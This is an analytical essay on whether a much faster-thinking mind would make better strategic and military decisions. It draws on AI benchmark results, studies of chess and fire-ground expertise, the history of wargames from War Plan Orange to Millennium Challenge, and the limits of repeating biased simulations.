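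More recent models seem to cope better. *Infrathon* (2026) tests agents on improving the software that AI systems run on, and compares one long run with two or four shorter runs that use the same total number of GPU-hours. The long run won nine of 12 comparisons. OpenAI's Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with several short ones on three. The best of four short runs did slightly better on average than a long one on the smallest pieces of software, but the long run won every time on whole systems.

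Early results don't reliably predict which agents will benefit from a long run. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed two benchmarks of long tasks and found that agents with similar early scores could make very different progress later. Average scores kept rising, but fewer and fewer models accounted for the rise. Extrapolating from a model's first hour to a subjective year could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate its progress.

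Open problems in mathematics are the hardest test of this kind, because nobody knows the answers, but a computer can still check them. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 of the most difficult and interesting conjectures among those still open in August 2026. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check line by line, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems tested, resolved two of the 68 (3%).

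One attempt per problem cannot show what a larger budget would achieve. Ten attempts at each of the 68 conjectures would solve about 18 if Astra had a 3% chance on every one, but only two if two were easy for it and the rest impossible. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 as solved by the end of October, by people or machines. Many of those solutions came from a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. So a fair number of the problems were solvable two months after attempts on a $300 budget had solved almost none. The page gives no cost for OpenAI's proofs, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from a better model.

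### Strategy without a verifier

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned against generalising from Astra's first mathematical results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports his argument that mathematics has right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems, while military strategy and most real decisions have neither.

Some tasks in a conflict have verifiers. An attacker who breaks into a computer network can see that the attack worked, a planner can check whether a convoy has enough fuel for its route, and a codebreaker can recognise readable text. The results for programming, mathematics and cybersecurity should carry over fairly well to this kind of work. One of the tests by McFadyen and colleagues is a simulated network attack with 32 steps. A newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulations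 of this type.

A model has no reliable way to check whether it should attack, retreat or negotiate. Voting among many attempts works only if the model is usually right. If a model choosing between two options picks the better one 60% of the time, a vote among a thousand independent attempts will almost always be correct. If it picks the better one 40% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong. The model cannot tell from the votes which case it is in.

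A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful. Suppose a mind drafts many plans, scores each one, and carries out the plan with the highest score. Suppose also that the plans' true quality and the errors in their scores both follow bell curves. The table shows how much better the chosen plan is than an average one, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the plans vary in quality.

| Plans considered | Perfect judge | Errors as large as the differences between plans | Errors three times as large |
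|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

Drafting more plans helps even when the judge choosing among them is poor. But if the judge's errors are three times as large as the real differences between plans, choosing from a million plans gives no better result than choosing from ten with a perfect judge. A speed superintelligence would therefore often gain more by improving its judgement than by drafting more plans.

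The table is also optimistic because it is based on bell-shaped errors. If the judge has a blind spot, like the simulation in which lorries never break down, drafting more plans makes it more likely that a terrible one will look excellent and be chosen. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found this danger with judges that share blind spots. It would get worse in a conflict if the opponent knew about the blind spot and could exploit it.

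The experiments closest to strategy are those where a model has to commit to a course of action. In the SELF-POT workflows, some models drafted two or four plans, chose one and carried it out with no chance to start again. Flash completed 78 of 160 tasks without drafting plans first, 82 after drafting two and 81 after drafting four. Several weaker models did worse with the planning stage than without it, largely because they failed to produce a plan or choose one. Opus 5.5 completed 148 tasks without the extra planning stage.

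The medical test in McFadyen and colleagues' study is also closer to strategic advice than mathematics is, because answers earn partial credit against criteria written by doctors. The token limit was about 600 times the usual budget, but the extra tokens helped less than they did in mathematics or cybersecurity. The scoring may miss some improvement, since a better answer earns no extra credit if the criteria do not cover what makes it better. On present evidence, a large increase in compute should improve strategic judgement less than it improves mathematics, but nobody has measured how much less.

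## What human experts gain from more time

A speed superintelligence thinks like a person but faster, so what people gain from extra time is one guide to what it would gain. Experts often seem to need very little time. Experienced fire commanders decide within seconds, and strong chess players still play well at a few seconds a move. This evidence is easy to misread because experts think longest about the problems they find hardest.

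### How fire commanders decide

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters' decisions for the US Army. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) recounts that the first fire chief he interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions," and said he just followed protocol.

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience, each about an unusual incident that had demanded expertise. They identified 156 points in these incidents where the commander could have acted differently. At over 80% of these points, the commander recognised the situation as typical and knew the typical response. At fewer than 12%, the researchers found some sign that the commander had compared two or more options.

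They built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. Suppose a commander arrives at a house with smoke coming from the kitchen window and recognises an ordinary kitchen fire. According to *Command decisions* (Tissington, 2004), by recognising the situation she also knows what to expect next, which goals are plausible, which cues matter and what people typically do. Here the typical action is to take a hose in through the front door. She imagines doing this and realises that the hose won't reach. If a longer hose would solve the problem, she changes the plan and gives the order. If nothing would, she considers the next option that comes to mind. She acts on the first plan that works when she imagines it, without asking whether a better one exists.

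According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the model's most important claim is that experience makes the first option a person thinks of a plausible one. The model belongs to naturalistic decision making, a field that studies how experienced people decide in their usual surroundings. Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, collected much of the field's early work, including a chapter by Beach and Lipshitz arguing that classical decision theory is the wrong standard for most human decisions.

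The interviews are better evidence of how commanders decide than of how well they decide, because nobody measured whether a commander with more time would have chosen better. The commanders described their thoughts from memory, usually within a year of the fire. They rarely saw themselves as choosing between options, so the researchers largely had to infer the decision points. To avoid steering the commanders towards intuition, the interviewers first asked about deliberate comparison and looked for other explanations only when they found no sign of it.

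Fire commanders may skip comparing options simply because they have no time for it. Fire Fighting in Canada quotes Klein's estimate that they make 80% of their decisions in under a minute. Klein and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which training in systematic decision methods improved people's decisions when they had enough time, but there was no evidence that it helped when time was short.

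At S = 1,000, a minute gives a fast mind almost 17 subjective hours, in which it could imagine hundreds of plans and compare them all. But it would still need to recognise what kind of fire it was facing, and 17 hours of thought can't replace 23 years of experience with fires.

### Strong players in fast games

Chess gives a better measure of quality, because a program can grade every move. Early research suggested that strong players lose little when they play fast. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) reached this conclusion by comparing moves from speed chess and ordinary games.

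Burns (2004) studied blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Innovations Report's *Chess masters are quick on the trigger* puts this at about 7.5 seconds a move. Burns found that blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings, although blitz allows less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results matched ordinary ratings most closely among the strongest players. He concluded that much of chess skill lies in fast processes such as recognising patterns.

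That conclusion is about differences between players, so it doesn't tell us how much worse each player gets in blitz. If blitz made everyone 300 rating points weaker, blitz results would still predict ordinary ratings just as well. Comparing a player's blitz, rapid and classical ratings has the same problem, because each rating is relative to other people playing at that speed. Someone rated 2,000 in both blitz and classical chess may play far worse moves in blitz but have the same rating because their opponents also play far worse.

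Simultaneous play is a fairer test, since only one side is short of time. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that a top grandmaster's rated skill was only slightly lower when he played about half a dozen grandmasters at once. That drop would still have taken him from first in the world to about tenth.

Later studies found that deliberation helps experts too. Chabris and Hearst (2003) found that grandmasters made more serious errors in rapid games than in slow ones. Moxley and colleagues (2012) asked players to think aloud about a position, then compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. The final choice was better on average for both experts and weaker players. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Skill*, a forum post about another study, notes that stronger players' performance fell more than weaker players' in fast games. The post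 suggests that weaker players already blunder so often that a few more make less difference.

These findings are compatible. A grandmaster's first idea is usually good, which is why grandmasters still play reasonably well in blitz, but five minutes of thought can improve it.

### Why long thinks go with mistakes

Professional chess players choose better moves when they move quickly. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games between players rated at least 2,500. Each player had at least two hours per game. The chance that a move was the best available, as judged by a strong chess program, was 2.3 percentage points lower for each additional minute the player spent on it.

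Hard positions cause both long thinking and mistakes, so the two appear together even if thinking helps every time. Suppose half of all positions are easy and half are hard, and a player can think for either 10 seconds or 60.

| Position | Right after 10 seconds | Right after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% |
| Hard | 40% | 60% |

The player always does better with 60 seconds than with 10. But if he spends 10 seconds on nine-tenths of the easy positions and 60 seconds on nine-tenths of the hard ones, about 90% of his quick moves are right, compared with 64% of his slow ones. Someone who compared his moves by clock time alone would conclude that thinking longer lowers his accuracy by 26 percentage points.

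Sunde and colleagues tried to remove this effect by accounting for the time left on the clock and two signs of difficulty: how much searching the program had to do and how much better the best move was than the second best. The penalty for each extra minute shrank from 2.3 points to 1.6. The remaining penalty may still come from difficulty, since a position that is simple for a program can baffle a particular player.

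They explain the pattern with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about the options until it favors one of them strongly enough. Evidence builds quickly when one move is clearly better, and the choice is usually right, but when the evidence is weak the person takes longer and is more likely to be wrong. More time still adds evidence, but the slowest decisions are mostly the ones where evidence was hard to get.

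Their data also suggest that time is useful. When players spent equally long on a move, those with more time left on the clock chose better moves. An extra hour left was associated with a chance of playing the best move that was about 3.6 percentage points higher. The researchers suggest that players with more time left may feel less stress.

*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal (2026)* examines positions that chess programs rate as equal but in which one side does better in practice. Using more than 15 million moves from 1,660 positions, it finds that players thought 67% longer on the side that tends to do worse. The positions themselves were evidently harder for that side to play. A player's bad day could not explain both the longer thinking and the worse results, because one check took thinking times from half of the games and results from the other half.

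### What an extra second is worth

Measuring the benefit of extra time requires players to think longer for a reason unrelated to the position. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2023) uses the game's time limit. On the chess site Lichess, players spent about 1.7 seconds longer per move in five-minute games than in three-minute games. Howard compared the same players at the same stage of a game under both limits and estimated that an extra second improved a move by about 0.03 pawns. Within each kind of game, moves that took a second longer were 0.02 to 0.04 pawns worse, which again reflects the selection effect of players thinking longer about harder positions.

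The estimate depends on the assumption that the time limit affects moves only through the time spent on them. But opponents also have longer to think in a five-minute game and may set harder problems. If they do, the true benefit is larger than estimated.

The gain from extra thinking time cannot stay at 0.03 pawns per second. The average move in three-minute games lost 0.92 pawns, so at that rate about half a minute more per move would have removed all mistakes, yet grandmasters with two hours on the clock still make them.

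Howard also gives averages for players who played at two neighbouring time limits. The group of players is the same within each row but differs between rows.

| Time limits for the game | Average seconds per move | Average loss per move, in pawns |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 30 seconds | 0.46 and 0.76 | 1.00 and 0.87 |
| 30 seconds and 1 minute | 0.93 and 1.36 | 0.97 and 0.88 |
| 1 and 3 minutes | 1.47 and 3.52 | 0.69 and 0.68 |
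| 3 and 5 minutes | 3.80 and 5.51 | 0.51 and 0.55 |
| 5 and 10 minutes | 5.97 and 9.46 | 0.59 and 0.50 |
| 10 and 15 minutes | 10.54 and 12.89 | 0.51 and 0.43 |

Losses were smaller at the longer limit in five of the six comparisons, but they did not fall steadily as time increased. They were almost the same in one-minute and three-minute games, even though players had more than twice as long per move in the latter. These are raw averages and the positions were not equally hard, so small differences mean little.

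How dangerous a position is can matter more than the time available. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied endgames with six or fewer pieces, which computers have solved completely. In these positions a move that throws away a win or a draw is certainly a mistake. They had 24.6 million such positions from amateur games online and 880,000 from top tournaments. They rated the danger of each by its blunder potential, β, the share of legal moves that are mistakes. A simple formula fitted the results fairly well:

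blunder rate = β ÷ (c − (c − 1)β).

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to pick a given sound move than a given blunder. It was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6% for amateurs and 1% for tournament players. When nine-tenths are blunders, it gives 38% and 8%.

In three-minute amateur games, the blunder rate rose steeply as the clock approached zero but was nearly flat once a player had more than about 10 seconds left. For players of similar strength, raising β by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than having 8 to 12 seconds left instead of over a minute. Extra time reduced blunders proportionally more for stronger players and proportionally less in more dangerous positions.

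The curve describes time left on the clock, and a player with a minute left may still move in three seconds, so the flat part does not show that 10 seconds of thought is enough. But the strong effect of danger suggests that a fast mind might gain more by using its time early to avoid difficult situations than by thinking through them later.

### Where players spend their time

People think longer about some decisions than others. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) tested whether players think longer where thinking is worth more, as they should under rational metareasoning. For each position in about 12.5 million games, they measured the benefit of computation as the difference in the chance of winning between a chess program's best move after a deep search and the move it chose after looking one ply ahead.

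Players thought longer when the benefit of deeper search was larger. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when deeper search would have raised the chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it would have added nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was about two-thirds of a second. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely. Players also thought longer when deeper search could plausibly have changed their choice but did not, which is reasonable because they could not know the result beforehand.

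Thinking for a long time about a chess move can gain very little. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, used a measure of difficulty that is highest when the two best moves are almost equal, and found that players took longer to move when this measure was higher. In such a position, a player who picks the second-best move loses almost nothing.

Weaker players also misjudge how long to think. Howard found that the best players stopped at about the point where another second would hurt their later moves as much as it helped the current one, but that weaker players took too long when their clocks were low. Lichess beeps and changes the clock's colour when a player's time is nearly out. After this warning, players moved faster and made bigger mistakes per move, which Howard interprets as a better use of their remaining time. Weaker players responded more strongly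 to the warning.

If players already spend their time on the moves that need it most, each extra minute helps them less than the one before. A mind with a thousand times as long to think would soon finish with the positions where thought helps most, and would spend most of its time on positions where it helps less.

### Doctors and trained intuition

Medical diagnosis resembles decisions in a conflict more than chess does, because doctors have to act on incomplete information. Norman and colleagues (2014) had about 200 Canadian doctors in training diagnose 20 cases on a computer. They told one year's group to be quick and the next year's to be careful and thorough. The careful group took about 89 seconds per case and the quick group about 69, but both diagnosed about 45% of cases correctly. As in chess, wrong answers took longer than right ones.

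By contrast, in a trial by ALQahtani and colleagues (2016), doctors under time pressure took about a third less time than a control group and diagnosed about a third of cases correctly, compared with half in the control group. The pressure itself, apart from the lost time, may have caused some of the errors. Together, the trials suggest that doctors lose accuracy when they have too little time and gain little from spending 20 seconds longer than they would choose to. Neither trial tested how well doctors diagnose when they have a day and a library.

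In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, best known for research on errors of intuition, and Klein, who had spent his career studying its successes, set out to find where they disagreed. They agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted if the expert's surroundings are regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with feedback to learn them. Chess and firefighting meet both conditions reasonably well, but long-range political forecasting does not, and a forecaster can feel just as confident and still be wrong.

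A speed superintelligence would have few wars to learn from, so it would have little practice of this kind. It could not rely on its first idea as a fire commander can, so it would have a greater need to compare options deliberately than the experts in these studies.

### From minutes to years

All of this evidence covers short thinking times. Lichess players in 15-second games spend about half a second on a move, while professionals with two hours for 60 moves can average two minutes, about 250 times as long. At S = 1,000, a mind given the same two minutes would have 33 hours to think.

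Correspondence chess before computers is the closest human parallel to speed superintelligence. Players had days for each move and could try out lines on a board, take notes and consult books. It would be hard to measure the value of the extra time from their games, because nobody knows how many hours they worked and they also benefited from the notes and books, which a fast mind would want too.

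People tire as well. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, found signs of fatigue in professionals over a single game. An exact emulation of a human brain would tire too. If it needed eight hours' sleep after every 16 hours awake, then at S = 1,000 it would have to sleep for 29 seconds after every 58, and would lose a third of its extra time. An emulation that could return to a saved, rested state would avoid this, but it would forget whatever it had not written down.

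People also tend to stop looking for a better answer once they have settled on one. Machines do not have to stop there, though some language-model agents do.

Over longer periods, thinking may make the thinker more skilled. Schut, Russek and colleagues report in *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking* that players who think longer learn more from their games. A fast mind could play chess against itself for subjective years and know the result of every game. To become an expert fire commander in the same way, it would need a simulator in which fires behave like real ones.

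## How well wargames anticipate real conflicts

To rehearse a war, a fast mind would also need a simulator that behaves like a real war. Armed forces have used wargames for this purpose for about two centuries. A fast mind could play thousands of games in the time a general staff takes to play one, and the record of past games gives some idea of how useful that would be.

### How a wargame works

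In a wargame, no real forces move, and the decisions of players on opposing sides shape what happens next. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) takes this definition from the wargame designer Peter Perla. Rubel headed the wargaming department at the US Naval War College at the time.

The organisers write a scenario, which sets out the forces, their positions and the political situation. The players form teams, usually Blue for their own side and Red for the enemy, and each team chooses its moves. Umpires work out the combined result of the teams' moves and tell each team only what its scouts could have seen. After the last move, everyone reviews what happened and why.

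In a rigidly assessed game, rules and tables determine the outcome of every movement, sighting and battle, often with dice. In a freely assessed game, umpires decide these outcomes using their judgement. They may know what situation the sponsors want to examine next and choose results that would produce it. Rubel thinks freely assessed games can reveal defects in a plan but cannot show who would win.

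People use wargames to predict outcomes, to expose problems and to train. Rubel calls the knowledge that wargames produce "indicative", meaning it points to possibilities and to likely causes and effects. Exposing problems is the least demanding use. In one of his examples, a state emergency agency learned from a game that it had to ask formally for federal help after a disaster instead of expecting it to arrive. This discovery did not require predicting an enemy's behaviour, and a fast mind with accurate facts about its own side could find many such problems.

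Prediction is harder, partly because people behave differently in games. Rubel observes that players take more risks than real commanders, since nobody dies and nothing comes after the last move. Umpires can also distort a game. In the college's Global War Game of 2000, Blue's commanders had to decide very quickly to avoid catastrophic losses. Under pressure from the game's directors, the small group playing the national leadership made fast, aggressive decisions. Blue struck first and won decisively, and the review concluded that fast command was very beneficial. Rubel considers that conclusion invalid because no real government would have decided so fast. A game that tested the value of a speed superintelligence could easily lead to the same mistake.

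### The US Navy and War Plan Orange

Between the world wars, students at the Naval War College played many wargames of a Pacific war against Japan. The later games followed War Plan Orange, the navy's plan for defeating Japan. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, the games led the navy to question its assumptions about a Pacific campaign and to invest in aircraft carriers and amphibious forces. But CIMSEC, a centre for the study of maritime security, points out that the navy also learned from analysis and from exercises with real ships, so the games were only partly responsible.

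Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific fleet, told students at the college in 1960 that so many people had gamed the war in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". A fuller version in Quotewise, a collection of quotations, excepts the kamikaze attacks near the end of the war.

Nimitz was claiming something like high coverage, a measure researchers use for repeated attempts by language models. He meant that almost everything that happened had appeared in at least one game. He did not claim that anyone could have picked out the right game in 1935. He was speaking 15 years after the war, when it was easy to remember the games that had resembled it. According to the Hoover essay, the story of the college's games is a myth, and Navy leaders often dismissed the games at the time. The essay argues that the games mattered mainly because they trained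 the officers who later ran the war.

### Japan in 1941 and 1942

In the summer of 1941, Japan's Total War Research Institute, a government school for promising young officials, simulated a war with the United States. *Initiation of Research on Gaming Simulation in Japan* (Ichikawa, 2007) reconstructs the game from surviving records. The 36 players were 33 on average, and only six came from the armed forces. They acted as a cabinet, while 34 specialists judged the effects of their decisions on the economy, public opinion, diplomacy and the fighting. They played seven rounds in August, which covered the period from August 1941 to October 1942.

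In the summer of 1941, young officials and officers at Japan's Total War Research Institute simulated a war with the United States. They concluded that Japan could lose within a few years because its economy was too weak. At the end of August they presented this to the prime minister and his cabinet. The army minister, Tojo Hideki, immediately forbade them to reveal it. Tojo became prime minister in October, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, and it surrendered in 1945.

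The game was right about the most important question, whether Japan would lose, and the players did not need to guess the enemy's moves to answer it. Fourteen of the 34 specialists worked on the economy, where they could compare supplies with needs. Later accounts have made the prediction sound more certain. In *Reflection by Prime Minister* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025), Ishiba Shigeru, then prime minister, cites the institute's prediction that defeat was inevitable. But historians can count the game as a success or a failure, depending on which part they choose. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of Pearl Harbor, which Ichikawa quotes, uses it as an example of Japan's failure to understand American psychology.

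The best-known failure to heed a game is the Japanese navy's exercise for the Battle of Midway, held aboard the battleship *Yamato* from 1 to 4 May 1942. The player commanding the American forces sent bombers from Midway island against the Japanese carriers. The dice gave nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, who was running the exercise, reduced this to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* still sank, but it was back in play for a later game. A month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships and two other carriers in the real battle.

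The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) defends Ugaki's correction as reasonable. In the real battle, large bombers from Midway attacked the carriers much as they had in the exercise, but every bomb missed. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage, so the dice had produced a result like the real one for the wrong reason. The story also depends on one witness, the pilot Fuchida Mitsuo, who published it in 1951 and gave false accounts of other events in the war.

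### The Sigma games on Vietnam

Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon ran a series of war games called Sigma about American intervention in Vietnam. The archive record for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members* (1964) describes a typical game, held in April 1964. Three teams of about 15 players made two moves each, and the umpires used their own judgment to decide the results. Some of the most senior people in the government played in the series.

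Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, report that the games produced similar results even with different scenarios, players and rules. The American team repeatedly bombed North Vietnam, North Vietnam kept fighting, and the war grew longer and less popular. General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam in a game in late summer 1964. His team responded to the bombing by sending more troops south, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985). An account of a 2024 event at the Hoover Institution says the games correctly predicted when the bombing would begin, when marines would land at Da Nang, and that the war might take 500,000 American troops.

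The United States began sustained bombing in 1965 anyway. The games had made two senior players, CIA director John McCone and under-secretary of state George Ball, less confident in bombing. Ball asked in 1964 why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had shown them to be ineffective. Other participants, including the air force general Curtis LeMay, said the games were biased and gave too little weight to air power. They had some grounds for suspicion, because umpires in a freely assessed game use their own judgment to decide what effect bombing has.

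Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results reached President Johnson. Robert Johnson, the State Department official who led the 1964 study, believed the president had probably read them. He also admitted that his committee could not suggest another strategy that would have prevented a communist victory. Policy makers would not accept a negotiated settlement and felt they had no alternative. More games would not have helped with that, since the dispute was partly about which outcome the United States could accept.

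Each Sigma game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run. A mind with S = 1,000 could do that work in an hour, but its superiors could still ignore the result.

### Games about the Persian Gulf

In July 1990, a few weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait, US Central Command held an exercise called Internal Look. *Exercise Internal Look* explains that earlier versions had assumed a Soviet invasion of Iran, and that General Norman Schwarzkopf changed the enemy to Iraq. The exercise gave his staff a head start on planning the defence of Saudi Arabia. Its success came mostly from his choice of enemy, which he made before play began.

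After the 1991 Gulf War, Schwarzkopf claimed that his command had wargamed the exact scenario. In the Dupuy Institute's *A story about planning for Desert Storm (1991)* (2022), an analyst who worked on the military's models at the time describes how poorly those models served him. Schwarzkopf desperately wanted to know when the bombing had weakened the Iraqis enough for a ground attack, and his staff had to search for a way to work it out.

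Casualty forecasts for the Gulf War were far too high. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) cites a September 1990 news report that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council expected 20,000 to 30,000 Americans to be killed or wounded. About 150 were killed in action and fewer than 500 were wounded, so even the lower figure was about 30 times too high.

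In 1999 about 70 American officials played a series of games called Desert Crossing, about an invasion of Iraq. HeraldNet's *War game predicted Iraq trouble* reports that they assumed 400,000 troops would be needed to keep order and seal the borders, and that even then chaos might follow. Chaos did follow the 2003 invasion, but the United States sent fewer than half that number, so the outcome doesn't show whether 400,000 troops would have prevented it.

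Millennium Challenge 2002 combined a computer simulation with exercises by thousands of real troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired marine general, commanded Red, an unnamed country in the Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side could not intercept them, then attacked with missiles and small boats and sank 16 ships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what Red could do. Van Riper gave up his command in protest and called the rest of the exercise scripted.

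The organisers had a reasonable case for continuing after the first battle, because they had planned weeks of other tests. But the battle had exposed a serious weakness, and critics feared that the official conclusions would hide it. The 2003 Iraq war did not test Van Riper's result, because Iraq had almost no navy.

### Ukraine in 2022

American intelligence agencies correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine in early 2022, but many officials and analysts misjudged what would happen next. In February, American news outlets reported that General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Ukraine held the city, and Russia had withdrawn its troops from around it by early April. Russia's leaders apparently expected a quick victory too.

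These were mostly intelligence assessments rather than games, but umpires take their figures for each side's strength from such assessments. A game whose umpires overrated Russia's supply system and underrated Ukraine's will to fight would probably have ended with Kyiv falling, no matter how many times people played it.

### Hits and misses

People remember the games whose forecasts came true. If 100 games each made one forecast with a 10% chance of being right, about ten would succeed, and a history of only those ten would make wargaming look far more accurate than it was. Large games also produce many forecasts, which makes it easier to find a correct one afterwards. Many games remain secret, and nobody has a complete list from which to calculate a success rate.

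Jacquelyn Schneider, who co-wrote the article on Sigma, warned at the Hoover event against judging a game by whether it predicted the future. Her warning makes sense for games meant for training or for exposing problems. But anyone who wants to choose a war plan by simulation needs to know how often the predictions are right.

### Experiments on forecasting conflicts

Researchers have measured how well a simple kind of game anticipates real conflicts. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared forecasts of decisions in real conflicts. Each participant read about a conflict and chose the most likely decision from a list. Some students used their own judgement, and 21 game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, made 99 forecasts. Other students acted out the dispute in the roles of the parties, and the decision they reached counted as their forecast.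 *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the comparison to eight conflicts.

| Method | Correct in five conflicts (2002) | Correct in eight conflicts (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Students using unaided judgement | 27% | 32% |
| Game theorists | 28% | 31% |
| Role-play | 61% | 62% |

An article in Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students' unaided judgement did about as well in the five conflicts as random guessing would have. *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong, 2002) reports the same for the game theorists. Armstrong, who worked with Green on this research, had earlier found a similar advantage for role-play. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020) summarises his review of five real situations, in which role-play was right in 56% of 143 predictions and unaided experts were right in 16% of 172.

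Role-play may work because each player reacts to what the others actually do. A forecaster working alone has to imagine each side's reaction to the other's reaction, and easily loses track. Role-play's success is encouraging for a fast mind because it could repeat the method thousands of times, and because the role-players were students without special expertise.

The experiments have serious limits. The first set contained labour, commercial and civil disputes, which differ greatly from wars. The forecasters chose from a short list of options, but the hardest part of anticipating an enemy may be thinking of the right option. The 105 role-play forecasts covered only eight conflicts, which gives much less evidence than forecasts about 105 conflicts would, because a single conflict that suits role-play produces many correct forecasts.

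The comparison with game theorists can also be disputed. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2009) notes that not all game theorists recommend their theory for forecasting particular conflicts. In the first study, game theorists forecast better than unaided students over all six conflicts together, but not over the five that students could act out. Armstrong, however, argues that the study's design favoured the game theorists and that the real advantage of role-play is therefore larger.

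How much repetition would help depends on how the success rate of about 60% is spread across conflicts. As with votes among language-model attempts, repetition helps if role-players have a 60% chance of being right about each conflict. If they are always right about three conflicts in five and always wrong about the other two, playing each one a thousand times will not raise the success rate.

### What repetition can remove

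The same limit applies to a simulation that estimates a number, such as how many days a besieged city will hold out. Suppose the city would hold out for 40 days on average if the same siege could be repeated many times. Because of a mistaken assumption about food supplies, the simulator's long-run average is 25 days, which gives it a bias of 15 days. Single runs also vary by chance around 25, with a standard deviation of 20 days and so a variance of 20², or 400.

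The average of n independent runs misses the truth by the bias plus a chance error. The chance error has an average of zero and a variance of 400 ÷ n, because independent errors partly cancel. When we square the total error and take its average, the term that multiplies bias by chance error therefore disappears, which leaves

expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ n.

| Runs | Bias² | Variance ÷ n | Expected squared error | Typical error (square root) |
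|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 400 | 625 | 25 days |
| 10 | 225 | 40 | 265 | 16.3 days |
| 100 | 225 | 4 | 229 | 15.1 days |
| 1,000 | 225 | 0.4 | 225.4 | 15 days |
| 1,000,000 | 225 | 0.0004 | 225 | 15 days |

Ten runs remove most of the error that repetition can remove, and the last 999,000 of a million runs make almost no difference. Reducing the simulator's bias by a third, to 10 days, would help far more. Ten runs would then give a typical error of 11.8 days, which is lower than a million runs of the original simulator would give.

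Repetition also makes the wrong answer look more certain. After 1,000 runs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.2 days on either side of 25. A planner who mistook that margin for the uncertainty about the real siege would be nearly sure that the city could not hold out for a month.

The real siege will also happen only once, so if its length varies by chance as much as the simulated lengths do, even a perfect simulator's prediction would typically be off by 20 days.

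Repeating a wargame is still useful, because human wargames are usually run only once. Rubel describes a classroom game in which a small Red force crushed a larger Blue fleet after five lucky rolls in a row, a streak with odds of about three in ten thousand. Anyone who saw only that game might have drawn the wrong lesson about the fleets. Thousands of runs would show that the result was a fluke, and military analysts already repeat computer simulations for this reason. Rubel adds that luck with dice may be a poor imitation of luck in battle, so even a million runs would measure only the odds built into the rules, which may differ from the odds at sea.

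Games can share an error even when different people play them. Rubel describes a military organisation that combined the findings of many wargames and gave more weight to findings that came up often. The same senior experts made the same comments at one game after another, so their opinions gained weight without any new evidence.

### Varying the assumptions

The best answer to the argument from bias is that a fast mind can change its assumptions about food, weather, morale and enemy plans between runs of a model. Rubel suggests something similar on a small scale, with repeated games in which the enemy leadership has different attitudes and internal politics.

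Suppose the planner builds many versions of the siege model. All of them share an error of 5 days from something the planner never thought to vary. Their other errors differ between versions and scatter evenly around zero, with a variance of 200. If the planner runs each version often enough to remove chance variation, the average of k versions has

expected squared error = 5² + 200 ÷ k.

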